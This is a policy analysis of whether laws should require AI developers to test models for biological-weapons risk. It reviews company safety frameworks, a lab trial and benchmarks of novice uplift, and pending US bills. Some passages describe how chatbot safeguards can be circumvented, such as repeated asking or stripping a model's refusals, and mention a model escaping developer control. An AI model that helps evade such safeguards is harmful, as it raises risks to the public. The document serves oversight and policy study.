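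A company can also avoid a duty tied to release by not releasing the model. But under the Commission's FAQ, using a general-purpose model internally counts as placing it on the EU market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that ran its customer service on its own large model would be covered. It is less clear whether a drug company would be covered if it used a model only to suggest molecules for its chemists to try, since any resulting medicine might not reach patients for many years. A model that handled only proteins would probably not count as general-purpose.

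Internal use can still be risky. Chan and colleagues regard insiders as a distinct risk because an employee may already have the access, laboratory and trust that an outside attacker lacks. California's reporting rule on internal use would not cover the drug company's protein model, which would be far too small to fall under that law.

### Should the rules follow capability?

There are good reasons to leave academic tools unregulated. Universities produce most biological AI models, often with no one on the team who knows how to test for weapons risk. Their tools also do a lot of good. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus might change and to speed up work on vaccines. In 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a biological model produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which pointed to a possible treatment.

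The present danger may also be small. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report, found that current biological models have limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. A broad duty to test might add to the risk, because hundreds of laboratories would have to try to generate dangerous sequences with their models and then keep the results secure.

These objections are strong against testing every biological model, or every one above a certain size, but weaker against a rule based on what a model can do. The study of 57 tools shows that experts can identify the worrying ones, and a rule limited to the 13 of high concern would have exempted more than three-quarters of the tools. Chan and colleagues propose duties that increase with capability. Before release, developers would have to check whether a model can generate hazardous sequences, predict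 how harmful a pathogen would be or help evade DNA screening, and whether retraining makes it more dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological risks, has published a framework for controlling access to biological tools by level of risk, according to its *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*.

Such a rule would give up the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that a developer can check in advance whether a model will cross it. The tests are also immature. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can do well on some of them by picking up simple patterns, such as the proportions of the different DNA letters, without having learned any real biology.

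A legislature could avoid some of these problems by starting with a model's purpose and training data, which the developer already knows. A model would need closer testing if it predicts the traits of pathogens or was trained on viruses that infect people. At least 38 models on Epoch AI's list used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Many of these presumably help with vaccines or surveillance, so the rule should require a test rather than impose a ban. The rule would also have gaps, since Evo 2 would pass a check on its training data even though users can retrain it. RAND plans a voluntary version, an online calculator that would estimate a model's risk from characteristics the developer enters.

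Under such a rule, the institute behind Model B would first declare what DNA data it had used. If the data came only from bacteria and plants, a short check might be enough. If they included human viruses, the institute would have to do a full evaluation before publishing the weights, even though the model used only a hundredth of the compute at which the American state laws apply. Model C would face a test in the United States as well as in Europe if it did about as well as the leading models on virology questions, and its $100 million in revenue would make no difference.

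## How well does testing work while it is left to developers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their leading models for biological risk and publish much of what they find, although no US law requires the tests. Other developers publish far less, and every company can rewrite its own rules. The tests are fairly good at measuring what a model knows but much worse at measuring how much it raises the chance of an attack. That weakness complicates the case for requiring any particular test by law.

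### What counts as a dangerous result

A safety framework constrains a developer only if it specifies which results would change the developer's plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

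A model that crosses the lower threshold can still be released, but with safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) and to exempt trusted users from some of them. It also pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards and protects the model's weights from theft. If a model crossed the higher threshold, the company would extend protections at least as strong to more uses and advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats.

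OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair of levels. A model's biological capability is "High" if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. This omission is serious because a trial with novices produces a percentage, and the framework gives no percentage to compare it with.

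Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and a lower alert threshold, which warns that a model may be getting close to one.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the three companies classified some recent models. Anthropic applied the safeguards for its lower threshold to Claude Opus 4.8 but judged that the model did not reach CB-2. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but took precautions with both. Gemini 3 Pro did reach the alert threshold.

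Developers base some of these judgements on comparisons with earlier models. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, and acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7 in the biological abilities that matter for risk. Such comparisons save work, but several small increases could add up to a large one that no single comparison would show.

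The classifications affect what customers get. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, routes most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for those subjects, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Developers also bring in specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, and give government testers such as CAISI access to their models.

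### Developers that publish less

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model it judged a high risk and to stop developing one it judged a critical risk. But a model posed a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta described, so Meta could discount any help that people could already get from a rival's model. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that it had tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, but it published no results for outsiders to check.

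xAI took a different approach in its framework of August 2025, which limits how often a model may answer dangerous requests. In xAI's tests, the model should answer fewer than one in 20. This is a reasonable check on a chatbot that people can reach only through the company's servers. It shows little about what the model could do for someone who had found a way round its refusals, and an attacker can also ask 20 times.

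The leading Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, so they have particular reason to test before release. DeepSeek does not appear to have published any evaluation of whether its models could help with a biological attack, and China's filing procedure does not require one. Much of the public evidence on open-weight models therefore comes from outsiders such as RAND.

### Were the Seoul commitments kept?

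Many of these companies first promised to test before release at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to define thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a framework explaining their approach by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

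The signatories could choose their own thresholds and tests, and nobody had the power to enforce their promises. Most of the leading American signatories published frameworks, but xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months and took about six months.

Several companies also released models before publishing the safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short document describing the model, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the company said it was fulfilling them. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August. A late report doesn't prove that the company tested late, but it keeps outsiders from objecting in time to affect the release, and the release of an open-weight model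 can't be undone afterward.

Independent reviewers have found that companies' evidence of testing is often missing or weak. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, concluded that the reports companies did publish mostly failed to support their claims, because they often gave strong scores on biology tests without explaining why a model with such scores was safe.

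This criticism is weaker than it was. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer argue that their best models know too little biology to be dangerous, and rely on safeguards instead. So an outside reviewer needs to know whether the safeguards work, and a biology score doesn't measure that.

### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The policy had included a commitment to pause since its first version, in September 2023, and kept it in each version up to 2.2, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

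Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The requirement to show that a model's risks remain low now appears mainly among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

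Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger the promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not committed to doing so.

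Biological testing was part of the reason for the change. Anthropic's explanation (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not make a strong case that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

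Anthropic made the change openly, kept its biological safeguards, and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But the policy guarantees an outside review only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and has been heavily redacted for the public. A report on a model whose main danger was biological could go without outside review unless the trust that helps govern the company asked for it.

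In May 2026 Anthropic also reworded its CB-2 threshold. The threshold previously referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but it now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may have been, but the new wording looks harder for a model to meet, and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

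OpenAI has likewise reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Both companies' promises therefore depend partly on what their rivals do. A law that applied to all of them would weaken this excuse for changing their requirements, except when the competitor is in a country without such a law.

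California's SB 53 does not necessarily stop developers from changing these policies. Anthropic, for example, handles its duties under the law in separate compliance documents, so the state may not be able to enforce the company's best-known policy.

### The randomised trial in a laboratory

The largest public test of whether chatbots help novices do laboratory biology is the trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and had them choose their materials from an inventory that included items they did not need.

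The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks serve as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

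Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those in the AI group who succeeded also did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate and final steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%.

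The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% and 27% for the two groups. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

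The trial also used older models. Participants began with Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and received GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, was one of two funders with a representative on the advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial started.

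### Tests done on a computer

Benchmark results are much more alarming. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and o3 was one of the models available to the novices in the laboratory trial.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* measured how well people do written and computer-based biology tasks with AI models. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience worked on coding and design problems, either with AI models or without them. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

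Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks for which the study had expert scores. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study also had few participants. Still, even the low end of the interval is a large gain, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards.

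Anthropic has tested people with more training. In a trial described in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable. Chan and colleagues also cite work showing that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA bought from a supplier. It remains unclear how many people could follow that guidance.

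Scores are lower when the questions are closer to daily laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments, and asked nine models to make suitable changes of their own. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others between 34.1% and 47.1%. There was still considerable room for improvement when only the best of ten attempts was counted.

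*LABBench2* (2026) reports a similar effect. It revised an older set of biology tasks so that models had to write their own answers and often find or read the relevant files. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. Both studies suggest that a high score on multiple-choice questions exaggerates a model's usefulness in a laboratory, but they tested ordinary research skills, so they do not show how well the models would handle work on a pathogen.

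BioTIER, another kind of test, published in July 2026, measures whether frontier models withhold dangerous information. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 requests. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from an ordinary user and answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology. Marshall and colleagues included the harmless requests because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless to scientists. They keep a public record of how leading models behave and offer the test to developers for use before release. The test does not measure what a model could do once someone had removed its refusals.

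### Why the two kinds of evidence diverge

Much of the difference comes from the person using the model. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. In the study of computer tasks, models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

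Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of failing cells might have helped a model find the fault. But heavier users of the models did no better in the cell task, so encouraging people to ask more questions would probably not have been enough.

The models also made mistakes that a novice could not catch. They gave good step-by-step advice on growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the other participants, and those requests were correct about as often.

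Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show physical work, such as how to keep a sample sterile, or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Success is also measured differently. A participant in the laboratory had to get every step of three long tasks right, whereas a benchmark can give credit for each correct answer. A model might therefore bring many people closer to success without increasing the number who succeed within eight weeks. The trial's results on intermediate steps fit that explanation but do not prove it.

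If novices fail mainly because they use the models badly, the danger could grow quickly as people get more practice or companies build better tools. If they fail because they lack manual skill, better chatbots will help less, at least until automated laboratories can do the work. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In the laboratory trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, but the researchers could check this only for the cell task, and almost all the participants were beginners.

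No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists with such work. According to a METR (2026) post by one of the laboratory trial's organisers, these studies would be considerably harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to design something new.

### Should a law wait for better tests?

Opponents of a testing mandate can cite much of this evidence. The quick tests no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, since several models beat the experts on them. The slow tests still can in principle, but their results come too late. METR notes that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running.

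No one can conclusively test whether a model would help someone build a bioweapon. In a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, Steph Guerra of RAND explained that "you can't test biology end to end" because researchers cannot have someone actually build one. Computer security is easier to test because testers can let a model attack a copy of a real system.

A poorly written requirement could even do harm. Suppose a statute allowed a model's release if a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant uplift. If the model doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of that size would miss the effect about 64% of the time, and the developer could then release a dangerous model with legal approval. A limit on virology quiz scores would create the opposite problem. Almost every leading model would exceed it, so the regulator would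 have to block them all or ignore the result.

Supporters of mandatory testing reply that the evidence is poor partly because testing is voluntary. Each company chooses its own tests and decides how much to publish, so nobody can compare the results to see which quick tests predict what happens in a laboratory. A duty to test and report in a common form would produce comparable results. It would also create steady demand for people who can run the studies.

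To get round the timing problem, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Developers would use the results to check whether the quick tests they run on every new model are informative. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of the expense is fixed, so adding a model to a trial already under way costs little. Model A's developer could pay for a trial with about 0.1% of its annual revenue, and companies could also split the cost.

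A shortage of skilled people, which METR considers the main obstacle, weakens the supporters' argument because a statute cannot quickly fix it. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year of full-time work. In Europe, the AI Act's duty to evaluate has not yet produced an agreed protocol for biology.

The evidence supports a duty to test and disclose the results more than it supports a fixed pass mark. Developers already run these tests, so large companies can evidently afford them, and the tests' immaturity is a reason to require full reporting of methods and uncertainty. A regulator could revise the list of acceptable methods as trials showed which ones were informative. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those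 arguments are good enough.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. METR limits its proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse. If a trial found a problem with Model A three months after release, its developer could tighten the filters. Model C's developer couldn't do this once it had published the weights, so it would need reliable evidence beforehand, when only the quick tests are likely to be ready. A law could make the developer wait for the next large trial, which might delay release by up to six months. Or the law could let the developer rely on expert red-teaming of a version that the testers had stripped of its refusals and trained further on virology. This would be faster but would leave more room for judgement.

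## What would the pending proposals change?

The American AI Security Act is the only bill described here that would have the government check whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons before its public release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The better-known FRONTIER Act would make developers explain how they assess such risks and let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but it would not itself require a biological evaluation. No bill clearly covers small DNA and protein models such as Model B.

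### The FRONTIER Act on testing

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require companies to disclose their testing but would not require government approval before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June that also dealt with education, cybersecurity and research, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the same approach to testing in the June draft.

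Like California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would include some heavily funded start-ups that earn too little to meet California's revenue test.

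The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers biological risk slightly better than California's does. California's law covers only "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the federal bill covers any assistance "that is not publicly available". Help that made a novice competent could therefore qualify, although the bill keeps California's exclusion for publicly accessible information.

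A framework must explain how the developer "carries out" its assessments of whether each model has a dangerous capability. This wording presupposes that the developer makes these assessments but doesn't specify a method, so a memo by staff scientists might be enough. But under Section 3, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and would then review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary could, for example, require every framework to include expert red-teaming on virology with the model's refusals switched off. Since developers must comply with their frameworks, such a requirement would amount to the third level of duty, testing to a set standard.

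The somewhat stronger reading of the bill is that the Under Secretary can dictate what a framework's protocols must do, as well as what the framework discusses. The bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and minimum requirements would achieve little if those protocols could be empty. A developer might argue for the narrower reading in court, because the bill asks for "information relating to how" the developer works. Even under the stronger reading, the government could require biological tests but would not have to, so an Under Secretary who disliked regulation could leave them out.

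### Audits and licensed verifiers

Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework, much as in Illinois. Companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. This requirement goes further than any of the three state laws. The verifier would examine internal use as well as released models. It could demand access to the company's systems, staff and unredacted records, which should allow it to run its own biological tests.

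The verifier does not have to finish any test before a release. It must report at least every six months, so a company could launch a model just after one report and wait almost half a year for the next. If the verifier determines that a model's new capabilities have invalidated its earlier approval, it must report this within seven days. Commerce can also order an extra assessment at any time.

Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This standard would be difficult to apply in biology. For Model A, it could mean comparing faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic, which nobody can reliably estimate. If a verifier recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about them. The bill does not directly require the developer to make the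 changes, although Commerce's regulations could.

A careless verifier could lose its licence, but victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

### Could Commerce stop a release?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing and later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the Act as "a visibility bill at heart" with strong enforcement powers.

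The bill's definition of "imminent" suggests that the Secretary could act when a release was about to create a biological danger, even if nobody was yet planning an attack. It defines the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk requires only a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. A developer could still argue that nothing is imminent until somebody is planning an attack, and a court might hesitate to stop a product because of laboratory tests that only approximate the real risk.

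The Secretary would also need evidence to issue an emergency order, and there may be little if nobody has run a biological evaluation. The emergency power therefore depends on the testing that the bill leaves to frameworks and regulations.

With an open-weight model, the order would have to come before release, because it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. It would cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

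Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The federal government has already used other means to halt models. Anthropic said that export-control restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". These interventions suggest that the government can sometimes stop a model without telling developers in advance which criteria it must meet, though they do not amount to a duty to test.

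### Which state laws would survive

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. "New" could mean obligations that states enact later, or any that go beyond the federal ones. Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal frameworks. If section 9 displaced the existing state laws at once, developers might temporarily have no legal duty to publish a policy on biological testing. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal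 replacements are ready.

The three areas do not obviously include a state law that only orders a developer to run its own biological evaluation. Such a law might survive, but the state would have trouble enforcing it because it could not require the developer to disclose the results or let an outsider check them. A state might also be free to regulate Model B. Section 9 refers to AI models in general, but it mostly concerns catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. A court would have to settle both points.

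On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. None of these changes would require a biological evaluation, but under a federal floor a state could require one, including for models smaller than the federal threshold.

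### The SAFE AI Act outline

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of their own bill on the same day as Trahan's. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would introduce compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger protections.

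The bill's full name, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, suggests that federal testing would be central. In the sponsors' announcement, Maloy says that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use and that the bill brings in outsiders to check their work. The announcement does not mention biology or say who would choose the tests. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the legislative text.

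### Two bills that put the government's test first

The American AI Security Act would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before a first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would have 30 days to complete its review, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

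This is the fourth level of duty, testing by an outsider. It only comes close to the fifth, approval before release, because the developer may deploy the model if the government misses its deadline. The deadline also limits the kind of biological test the NSA could run. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, so even the extended period would leave only a few days to recruit participants and analyse the results. The agency would probably rely on benchmarks, agent tasks and red-teaming, and it would presumably need biologists from elsewhere in government. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA.

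Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require anyone deploying an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

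To avoid the bar on deployment, a developer must participate and supply materials, but it does not have to pass the tests. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, but nothing in the bill lets the department refuse a release because of what the report finds. The bill does not mention biology. It requires the department to test for "adverse AI incidents", including the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation could turn a system into a weapon. Help with either a pathogen or hacking would fit that description, and the department could choose which to test first.

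S. 2938 could still lead to stricter rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly with licences. MIRI, a group that campaigns on the risk of superintelligent AI, welcomes this part of the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Two of the companies that these laws would regulate have written their own proposals. Both already test their models for biological risk, so a duty to test would require little extra work from them and more testing from competitors that do less.

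Anthropic's draft bill became public in October. The company says the bill would require developers to test frontier models, be open about what they find and have independent evaluators examine them, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from the developer's control.

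The policy framework on which Anthropic based the draft covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The descriptions of the draft do not specify who would set the standard for the tests, so the draft seems to create the second level of duty and part of the fourth.

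Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an order directly, while Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a judge first, which supports his view. The draft would also bar every other part of the government from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a clause because it lost access to its own models for nearly three weeks in June. A neutral drafter might want one too, since a court can check whether officials are acting on evidence or punishing a company they dislike.

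OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release but would not let CAISI block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would therefore impose the fourth level of duty but not the fifth. A developer could still release a model after a bad result, though ignoring a government warning would make a later negligence case much harder to defend.

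### A duty for biological models

*AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bloomfield and colleagues, argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and that governments should pass laws requiring developers to evaluate advanced biological AI models before release. The requirement would apply to models trained with very large amounts of computing power or on especially sensitive biological data, so most academic tools would be exempt. Model B might be covered because of its data, even if it used too little computing power to meet the threshold.

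None of the federal bills adopts this approach. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained on broad data for general use, and it lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. S. 2938 applies to any kind of AI system, so it could cover a DNA model, but the largest known biological models have used about a hundredth of the compute needed to meet its threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The American AI Security Act leaves more to regulation, but it refers to "foundation models", a term that usually means general-purpose ones. The DNA-screening bill, S. 3741, would place its duties on gene synthesis companies.

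Little would change for developers of biological models if Congress passed all of these bills. The FRONTIER Act might still cover some of the danger, because its definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, can include a frontier model used together with other software. A verifier could test whether a frontier model can operate a biological model, but could not require the biological model's developer to do anything.

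### The proposals against the five levels

| Proposal | Biological evaluation before release? | Whose standard? | Who could stop a release? | Level of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Only if regulations or the developer's framework demand it | The developer's, above a federal minimum | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | 1; regulations could raise it to 2 or 3; part of 4 for the largest companies |
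| Trahan's revision | No change announced | No change announced | No change announced | No change announced, but states could go further |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not specified in the announcement | Not specified | The government, in an emergency | At least 1, with an outside check |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, by the NSA | The government's | The NSA, if it meets its deadline | 4, close to 5 |
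| S. 2938 | Federal testing, but the bill does not name biology | The Energy Department's | Nobody, once the developer takes part | 4 |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing for serious risks | Unclear | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | 2, with part of 4 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Testing for severe risks, by CAISI | CAISI's | Nobody | 4 |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Yes, for advanced biological models | Tests that governments would help develop | The government, if the results justified it | About 3 |

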